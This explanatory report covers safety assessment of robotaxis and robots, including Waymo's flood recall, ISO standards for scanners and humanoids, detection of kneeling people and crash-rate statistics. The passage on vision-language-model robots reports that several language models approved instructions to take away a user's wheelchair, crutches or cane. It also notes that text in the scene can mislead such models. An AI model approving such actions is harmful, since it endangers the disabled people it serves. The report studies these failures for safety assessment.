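In San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae. It didn't stop the service until after 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after passengers and passers-by had filmed stationary cars. The mayor counted at least five stuck on flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one as disabled and blocking traffic. The public accounts don't establish how many had driven into water, which would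 call for more caution, and how many had stopped because of it, which would call for better places to stop.

Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, suspending the service at 4 a.m. because of the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

It is unclear whether Waymo has filed a final remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' November account of the recall mentions only the tighter weather limits and Waymo's statement that it was working on further software safeguards. Similarly, Rivers reports that Waymo has stopped driving on freeways while it works on a remedy for cars that enter closed lanes.

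An assessor can test a weather restriction on past storms by comparing the roads it would have closed, hour by hour, with the places where drivers and emergency services reported water. If a third of the flooded roads would have stayed open, the car needs its own reliable way of stopping for water. The first car to detect a flood can also close that road to the rest of the fleet.

### What caution costs

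Most of these layers make the car slow down or stop more often, which creates other risks, such as rear-end collisions. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 45 mph brakes at 7 m/s² for an object that isn't there. A driver following one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes equally hard, and hits the robotaxi while travelling about 23 mph faster than it. If the robotaxi had braked at 3 m/s², the same driver would never have come closer than about 14 metres. The driver may be legally at fault for following too closely, but a safety assessment should still count the injuries.

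A stationary car can also harm people without touching them, for example by delaying an ambulance. The Dallas Observer reports that video from a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026 shows a Waymo car blocking an ambulance. The report does not establish whether the delay affected any victims. Waymo said in its blog post before the November storms that one reason for the pause was to keep roads clear for emergency crews.

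Software can stop many cars at once, which rarely happens with human drivers. In April 2026 a system malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu standing in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). A rule that stops a car when it cannot interpret its surroundings may be safe for a single car but can block ambulances from a district if it stops a hundred cars together.

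False alarms do much more harm in some layers than in others. Remembering a pedestrian's movement unnecessarily has almost no effect, and slowing down a little delays the car by a few seconds. Emergency stops and blocked lanes are much more disruptive. To judge whether a developer has found a reasonable balance, an assessor needs to know the number of needless hard stops per thousand miles, the number of minutes stopped cars blocked a lane, and every recorded delay to an emergency vehicle. Firefighters and police should also be able to move a stopped car themselves without waiting for a remote worker.

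## Detecting people near industrial, mobile and humanoid robots

A robot arm in a factory can stop for every uncertain object with only some loss of production, whereas a car that did so would block traffic. Many robots therefore don't have to recognise people. A certified sensor monitors a zone around the machine and stops it when anything enters, whether a worker, a trolley or a falling box. Learned vision is meant to recognise people so that the robot can keep working when something else comes close. This saves time, but the robot won't stop for a worker whom the software mistakes for a trolley.

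### What a safety laser scanner guarantees

A safety laser scanner is a lidar that sweeps one flat plane, often at shin height, and constantly tests itself for faults. The user defines an outer warning field and an inner protective field on that plane. In the robot cells studied in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when she reaches the protective field:

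speed = normal speed × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, d₀ is the edge of the protective field and d₁ is the edge of the warning field. If the edges are at 1.5 and 3.5 metres, the robot runs at half speed when somebody is 2.5 metres away.

Manufacturers specify what a scanner will detect. At one setting, Keyence's *Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* detects any object at least 70 millimetres across that reflects at least 1.8% of the light and moves at up to 1.6 metres per second. Even a leg in dark trousers normally meets these conditions. The scanner then signals a stop within 60 to 480 milliseconds, depending on how many scans must confirm the object.

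The guarantee covers only the scanned plane. The scanner does not detect somebody who leans over the plane from a platform. A person who runs towards the robot moves faster than the specification allows for.

### Performance levels and failure rates

ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a to e. The grade depends partly on how often the function fails dangerously, leaving the machine running when it should stop.

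| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1–11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11–38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38–114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114–1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140–11,400 years |

Rockwell Automation lists 8 dangerous failures per 100 million hours for a safety scanner with a service life of 20 years. At that rate, 1,000 scanners running all year would have about 0.7 dangerous failures. The rate falls in the band for level e, but the levels also require redundancy and self-testing, and the scanner is suitable only for level d.

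The failure rate of a safety function is the sum of the failure rates of its parts. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), who work at Siemens, cite one of the company's emergency stops in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The button contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the controller with its input and output modules 5.0, and the two switches that cut the power 1.5. The total is about 7.4 per billion hours, which meets performance level e.

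### Why a neural network is hard to certify

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that safety standards limit the probability of random faults, such as a worn-out component, and prescribe development methods to avoid systematic errors, which are mistakes in the design.

A network that fails to recognise a kneeling worker has made a systematic error, because it would miss the worker again if given the same image. Engineers cannot find this error by reviewing the program, because no line of code defines what a person looks like.

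*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a conflict between probabilistic perception and standards that require deterministic behaviour. The prototype runs perception, computation and control on two parallel channels and aims for performance level d. The second channel protects against a failed processor, but both channels may still miss the same worker.

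Testing could fill the gap in principle. Suppose ten people approach a robot every hour and the network is allowed one dangerous miss per million hours, the upper limit for level d. That is one miss in 10 million approaches. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent approaches without a miss. A few workers walking past the same robot for a year would not provide them.

Developers can still use uncertified vision to make a robot slow down or stop more often, because the certified sensor continues to protect people if the vision fails. That sensor may not protect people if vision allows the robot to move faster or closer to them than the sensor alone would permit.

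### The protective separation distance

A robot that shares space with people has to start stopping while the person is still far enough away. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the standard formula for this distance:

Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

In the table's example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react (Tᵣ), and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds to stop (Tₛ), slowing evenly. The last column adds 0.3 seconds for a slower vision system.

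| Term | Meaning | Fast sensor | Slower vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped: 1.6 × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) | 0.80 m | 1.28 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake: 1 × Tᵣ | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Sₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
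| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Sₚ | Protective separation distance | 1.35 m | 2.13 m |

The extra delay adds about 0.8 metres because the person and the robot both keep moving during it.

The assumed human speed matters just as much. Drives and Controls' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025) gives the standard values as 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed only 0.8 in its experiment because the workspace was small. With that robot's total reaction and stopping time of 0.23 seconds, using 0.8 instead of the standard walking speed shortens the distance by 18 centimetres. In the example above, somebody running at 3 metres per second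 would cover 0.7 metres more than the formula allows for.

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured these quantities for deep-learning vision. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. A depth camera and one of four kinds of neural network located the person, and the robot slowed to a speed at which contact should not injure her.

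With the slowest network, almost 0.9 seconds passed between the camera capturing an image and the robot reducing its speed, and a person can walk 1.4 metres in that time. The most accurate method located body parts to within about 15 centimetres in depth when they were within 4 metres of the camera, but at 6 metres some errors exceeded half a metre. With the best method, the robot still completed its task over 15% faster than with a safety scanner, partly because the scanner requires a large allowance for how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before it is detected.

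That result comes from one person doing one task, and Bricher and Müller do not present the system as certified or ready for use. They also found that the software did not detect a person in some poses. The formula's Z_d term accounts for error in a person's measured position but not for failing to detect them, so no value of Z_d can make such a system safe.

Himmelsbach and colleagues propose that a robot arm keep a shorter distance from machines than from people, so that it need not slow down for every transport vehicle. Their thermal cameras could detect an operator up to 4 metres away. But clothing and helmets hide much of a person's heat, and if the system mistook a person for a vehicle, the robot would come too close. A zone sensor cannot make this mistake because it does not classify objects.

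### What ISO 10218 and the mobile-robot standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the second part of the standard, because only a complete application can be collaborative. An arm that moves gently enough to touch a person safely becomes dangerous when it holds a knife, so a buyer can't rely on the robot's certificate.

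The new edition takes in most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for collaborative work, and includes binding rules for calculating separation distance. IBF Solutions lists three permitted kinds of collaboration:

- In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops as somebody approaches.
- In power and force limiting, contact may happen, but the robot must stay below limits for force and pressure.

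Only speed and separation monitoring depends on detecting people at a distance. An assessor who doubts the perception system may prefer force limiting, which still works when detection fails but restricts the robot's speed and tools.

The old edition often required level d for every safety function. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the level now depends on a risk assessment of each function. This avoids excessive requirements for weak robots, but an assessor also has to check the risk assessment.

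ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks and many mobile robots in factories, and it specifies two cylinders for testing personnel detection. One is 70 millimetres in diameter and stands upright like a leg, and the other is 200 millimetres across and lies on the floor like a body. A scanner mounted 30 centimetres above the floor would miss the cylinder lying down. The scanner's protective field has to grow with the truck's speed, and SICK sells scanners that can store up to 128 fields for this purpose.

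Neither standard covers a robot that has to balance. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

### Why a humanoid robot cannot simply cut its power

A conventional robot arm is safe without power because its brakes hold it still, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. It therefore has to keep its balance while stopping, which requires its motors, sensors and balancing software to keep working.

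Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, with a light curtain across the open side. When something breaks the beams, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless command to stand still. The signal takes up to about 0.12 seconds to reach the robot's software, and the robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. If it has one foot in the air, it has to finish the step first. Stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

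A person walks 1.8 metres in the worst case of about 1.1 seconds. The cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres, so the light curtain would have to be well back from the robot's working area. The robot's movement towards the person adds to this distance.

The researchers also interrupted the wireless connection 12 times, and the robot came to a balanced stop each time. However, 12 successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22%. The light curtain and controller can have known failure rates, but nobody has established one for the balancing software, so the complete safety function has no performance level.

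ISO is developing a standard for balancing robots in industry, ISO 25785-1, which has reached the committee-draft stage. It will cover robots on legs or balancing wheels that could become unstable without power, but not robots in homes or places open to the public. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028.

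Humanoid robots are reaching the market much sooner than the safety standards written for them. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи*. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a guide that found none of the five ISO texts it examined on humanoid and legged robots had been published. Until a standard exists, an assessor can require barriers that keep people beyond the reach of a falling robot, or a wheeled base that stays upright without power.

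### Robot injuries and the role of perception

In November 2023, a robot arm at a vegetable packing plant in South Korea seized a man who was inspecting it and crushed him against a conveyor belt. Early reports said the robot had mistaken him for a box of peppers. Police reportedly described it as a simple machine for moving boxes and thought a box in his hands might have triggered it. If so, the robot detected the box correctly but had no effective way to detect the man. A zone sensor that stopped the arm whenever anyone came within reach should have prevented the death, unless he needed to switch the sensor off for the inspection.

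Maintenance is a recurring problem because it brings people inside the safeguards. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017, most of them involving stationary robots. Those figures are of little use for judging the risk from today's mobile robots.

Most injuries in automated warehouses probably have little to do with perception. Researchers at Boston University and George Mason University found that severe injuries fell by about 40% in Amazon warehouses with robots, while less severe injuries rose by 77%. Faster, more repetitive work may explain the increase, and a better person detector would not prevent strain injuries.

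Humanoids have also raised concerns about control and strength. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Unitree H1 that lost control and damaged equipment during a test in July 2025. Reports attributed the incident to a malfunction, and there is no clear evidence of a perception error. The paper also cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleges that the company's robots can strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. If so, failing to detect a person even once could be fatal.

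Delivery robots mix with the public, so their operators can't fence off a zone around them. The role of perception in the best-known cases is mostly uncertain:

- In September 2023, a Starship delivery robot reversed into a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, according to her lawsuit. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* reports that the suit alleges defective sensors and software, but also that a remote operator failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene* adds an allegation that the robot hit her again on the ground. Starship denies liability and argues that her own actions contributed to her injuries.
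- A cyclist in New Jersey says that a delivery robot struck him and plans to sue, according to Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*.
- Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, describes a robot that entered traffic in Estonia and caused a collision with a bus. It is unclear whether the robot failed to detect the traffic or detected it and crossed anyway.

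A stationary robot can also endanger people with disabilities. In 2019, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh said that a delivery robot waiting on a kerb ramp had blocked her way out of the road. In September 2025, a widely shared video showed a delivery robot and a man on a mobility scooter colliding in West Hollywood. Even a robot that detects wheelchairs reliably can block one if its software allows it to wait on a kerb ramp. Such a robot needs a rule to keep ramps clear, whether or not anyone is in view.

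### Finding people who kneel, lie down or are partly hidden

Detectors trained mostly on standing people may fail on building sites, where much of the work happens near the ground. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) studied this problem for robots that help install solar panels. They rendered 200 construction scenes with the same simulated people first standing, then kneeling, squatting, bending or in other recorded poses. A detector found about 55% of the people when they were standing and 37% when they were in the other poses.

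Kneeling people take up less height in an image, which explains only part of the gap. In a subset of 130 people who were not crowded together, the gap was 29 percentage points. Shrinking the standing figures to the height of the posed ones reduced the gap to 18 points.

After its general training, the detector was trained on only 200 construction images, so a deployed one should find more people. Replacing one set of simulated people with another also changed the result by 17 points, which shows how much such tests depend on the simulated people used. The detector's relative weakness with low poses is therefore more informative than its detection rates.

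Agarwal and colleagues also found a likely reason why such weaknesses persist. Their software for preparing training data discards people whose joints it cannot locate confidently. By four measures, people in low poses passed this filter only 26% to 66% as often as others. The filter therefore removes many of the examples the detector most needs. They recommend keeping the box around a person for detector training even when the pose estimate is poor.

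A home robot may also need to find someone who has fallen. *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017) describes a robot with a depth camera 1.16 metres above the floor. The software divides the scene into small patches, classifies each as part of a person or not, and combines detections from several viewpoints. It rejects detections outside the free floor space on its map, which removes false alarms from furniture but could also make it miss a person lying across a low table.

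Repositioning a sensor can reduce how often people are hidden from it. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) tests lidar pointed down from an industrial crane, where a pallet is less likely to block its view of a crouching worker than at floor level. The factory robots in *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) project a line of laser light onto the floor and use a camera to detect breaks in it. The line is only about half a metre ahead, so a robot has room to stop only if it is moving slowly. The system detected shoes and tools but sometimes missed very thin objects, such as cable ties.

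An assessor can place a standing, kneeling, lying or half-hidden dummy in the robot's path, using a pallet to hide it, and record which sensor stops the robot each time. If only the learned vision system responds to the dummy on the floor, a person lying there has no certified protection, even if the robot stops in every run.

### Robots run by vision-language models

Some newer robots use a vision-language model to turn camera images and spoken requests into actions. Text in the scene can mislead these models, and they can also respond badly to people they have correctly identified. In 2025, researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University reported that several language models approved instructions for a robot to take away a user's wheelchair, crutches or cane. They tested the models' answers, not physical robots, but the result shows why an assessor should test a robot's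 decisions as well as its ability to detect people.

Huang and colleagues use a language model in a more limited role, to translate written safety regulations into conditions that a program can check. Engineers can inspect a condition such as "stop if a person is within 1.5 metres" before the robot moves, which they cannot do with a decision the model makes while the robot is operating. The condition still will not stop the robot if the vision system does not detect the person. A separate certified sensor should therefore be able to stop the robot whatever the language model or the vision system outputs.

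## Estimating risk from driving records

A safety scanner comes with a stated rate of dangerous failures, but nobody can look up such a rate for a robotaxi, so an assessor has to estimate it from the miles the vehicles have driven and the crashes they have had.

### What a record without deaths proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of this is

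P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would therefore have a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

US roads have had between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles in recent years, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A fleet would have to drive about 210 to 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Pedestrian deaths are rarer, at about 7,000 a year in 3.2 trillion miles of driving, so showing a lower rate for them would take about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death.

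Each death in the record increases the number of miles required. The table uses the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

| Deaths in the record | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed, all deaths | Miles needed, pedestrian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million | 1.4 billion |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million | 2.2 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million | 2.9 billion |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

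This argument became famous through the figure of 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before cars went on sale. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, but objects that such estimates rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The exact limits in the table avoid that problem, but the distances are still long.

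In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 51 million of them in the last three months. That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's best-known example, but the example assumes no deaths, and at least one occurred during Waymo's miles.

The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. One was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco. In another, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car in Arizona. The third killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August, after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

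Comparing this record with that of human drivers requires the rate at which drivers are involved in fatal crashes, regardless of fault. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles in the areas where Waymo operated, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the death rate partly because a collision between two cars counts once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements in Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had two, an equally dangerous fleet would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. This is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths.

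### Waymo's results for injuries

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. The table shows Waymo's results for 271.3 million miles on roads other than freeways. The expected figures estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's counts but assume the human figures are exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

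| Crashes in which somebody was hurt | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% (79–85%) |
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
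| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100%) |

The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. Their *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (interval 87–99%) than the human benchmarks. It found significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists as well.

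Teoh and colleagues checked the record independently with a different method. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Sixty-four of the crashes that might have been reportable involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That rate is 68% below the rate for human drivers, with an interval of 60–75%.

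The data include too few crashes to show whether Waymo's crash rate with pedestrians or cyclists is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo had one qualifying pedestrian crash, so its rate could be anywhere from 97% lower than the human rate to 69% higher. It had three cyclist crashes, so that rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer figures are much more informative because they cover five times the distance and include minor injuries that people might not have reported to the police.

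### Operators that publish crashes but not miles

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, while the other companies in the IIHS data do not release theirs. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. Zoox, for example, had 18 crashes in California in 2026 by the time of the Los Angeles Times article. That many crashes would be a poor record over 1 million miles but a good one over 20 million.

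Tesla's robotaxis were in three crashes in about their first 7,000 miles in Austin, which is too few to estimate a useful crash rate. Tesla has long published miles per crash for its driver assistance, but those figures measure the car and its supervising driver together. US crash reports do not cover Chinese fleets such as Baidu's. Comparing those fleets with human drivers would require the fleets' mileage and human crash rates from the same cities, with crashes defined the same way.

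Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a comparison that doesn't require mileage, between the mix of crash types for all US operators and the mix for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. With Waymo excluded, the ratio was about one to seven, but so few crashes remained that the true ratio could be almost one to two. The crash mix shows which crashes are relatively rare for these cars, but a fleet with a reassuring mix could still crash too often.

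### Disputes about the human benchmark

The uncertainty in comparisons between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers comes almost entirely from the number of Waymo crashes. People drive billions of miles in the same cities, far more than Waymo, and adding more human miles would barely narrow the uncertainty intervals.

The choice of roads matters much more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Waymo raises its benchmark by almost half to allow for unreported crashes. It also gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, whereas the lower figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' figure. Waymo's benchmark better matches where its cars drive, and the second comparison is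 harsh on Waymo because its count includes every alleged injury. But the size of the estimated benefit depends heavily on how the benchmark is adjusted.

Neither benchmark accounts for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than humans do, the comparison may be unfair to Waymo.

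An average can also hide a condition in which vehicles perform badly. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared crashes in similar circumstances. Vehicles with automation did better than human-driven ones in most circumstances, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn and dusk as those of human-driven vehicles. Low sun could be one reason. The study mixed driver assistance with automated driving systems, so the figure does not apply to Waymo's cars specifically, but it is a good reason for an assessor to ask for results by light level.

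Under-reporting affects the data on human drivers more. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises its human benchmark to correct for this. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no such correction, and the reductions are still 95% for serious injuries and 82% for airbag deployments, so errors in the correction are unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

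Driverless cars are also often empty, so there are fewer people in them to be hurt. Among the more serious crashes that Jang studied, somebody was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty seats also cannot explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists.

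A more basic objection is that the average driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo would need to know how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel to calculate those drivers' crash rate, and no such data exist. A comparison with average drivers can show whether using autonomous vehicles for their trips would reduce injuries, but not whether the vehicles are as safe as they reasonably could be.

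### Disputes about Waymo's data

Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. This avoids arguments over blame but includes crashes that no perception system could have prevented. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

Such judgements are uncertain because the companies write the descriptions. Jang had a language model decide from the text which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking one, but the model identified only 7 of them. Assigning fault can also hide a perception error, because a driver who runs into a robotaxi may get the blame even if the robotaxi braked for an object that wasn't there. Waymo's table shows the smallest reduction for rear-end crashes, and needless braking could be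 part of the reason.

Insurance claims are another check, because insurers investigate who has to pay. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re worked on the comparison with Waymo, so the result is only partly independent.

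Software updates make old miles less relevant. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, including those driven by versions it no longer uses. It says that most of the miles are recent and that dividing them into small groups would leave too few crashes to analyse. An assessor can partly check recent performance by subtracting the totals in Waymo's previous data release from those in the latest one. In the second quarter of 2026, its cars had about 1 injury crash with a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 12. These figures are approximate because Waymo revises its benchmarks between releases, but they show no sign that recent versions are worse.

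Checking one new version is much harder. If it drives its first million miles without an injury crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 injury crashes per million miles. That is just below the human benchmark of 3.77, but more than four times Waymo's current rate. The new version could therefore be several times as dangerous as the old one and still have a clean record. Miles driven in old conditions are also weak evidence of safety in new ones. Waymo's current cities have almost no snow, and its results leave out freeways because it has driven too little on them.

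Company authorship is a reasonable concern, although Waymo publishes its mileage, crash list and benchmarks so that others can repeat the calculation. The IIHS study reached a similar conclusion with different methods, but it relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and leaving out a serious one would be risky. Reports can still be incomplete, as when Cruise failed to report fully how its car had dragged the woman in San Francisco.

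Taken together, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same kinds of road. The exact size of the reduction is less certain, and the results do not apply to other companies' vehicles.

### A good crash rate can hide a total failure

A car can fail every time in one situation and still have a low injury crash rate overall. Suppose a robotaxi never recognises deep floodwater, meets it once in 10 million miles, and injures somebody in half of those encounters. This would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.72, which is still 81% below the human benchmark.

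Many failures also never enter the count. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, and other drivers often make room for a car that has misjudged a gap. Waymo built up this good record in the same years that it recalled its software over failures involving a utility pole, school buses and floodwater. The record and the failures are compatible because the crash rate measures total harm so far, while a repeated failure shows where the next injury is likely to occur and may affect every car in the fleet at once.

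The same problem applies to small groups of people. If wheelchair users made up 1% of the pedestrian injuries expected from human drivers, human drivers would be expected to injure about one wheelchair user over Waymo's mileage. A fleet no better than human drivers would injure none about 39% of the time, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the cars detect wheelchair users. The tests on different groups of people described earlier are therefore still necessary.

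Crash counts also do not show how many crashes perception errors caused. The federal reports record speeds, damage and injuries, but not whether the detector found the other road user. Their written descriptions sometimes omit much simpler facts. Jang found that at least 18% of the descriptions of crashes with an airbag deployment gave no indication that an airbag had deployed, and at least 46% of the descriptions of crashes involving a police agency did not mention the police. Almost all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read also contained redactions.

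A developer can fill this gap from its own logs. For every crash, it can record which of the six questions in the accident analysis was the first to be answered "no". It should include crashes in which someone else hit the car. An assessor can then check a random sample of these records against the raw sensor data.

### Minor crashes and near misses

Judging a new version by injuries means exposing people to it until enough injuries occur, so developers also look at more frequent events, such as minor collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor events, but not in the rate of serious ones.

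However, minor collisions have different causes from deadly ones. A car may get better at avoiding scrapes in car parks without getting any better at detecting pedestrians at 45 mph. Reporting rules can also change the count. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026. But in June 2025 the federal government stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts, which accounts for part of that fall.

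Near misses provide even more data. A developer might count every time a car comes within one second of a collision or has to brake harder than 6 m/s². Suppose this happens 100 times per million miles, and a new version reduces it to 70. The difference would be fairly clear after each version had driven a million miles. Detecting the same 30% reduction in injury crashes would take about 150 million miles per version, based on Waymo's current injury crash rate.

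The main weakness of near-miss counts is that the car usually identifies its own near misses. If it drives past a child at half a metre without detecting her, its log contains no near miss, so a worse detector could produce a better record. To avoid this, the developer has to search the raw recordings with a separate, more powerful detector that can also use later images, and have people check a sample. Developers also need past data showing that near misses and deaths rise and fall together before they can assume that halving one halves the other.

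### Driver interventions and simulation

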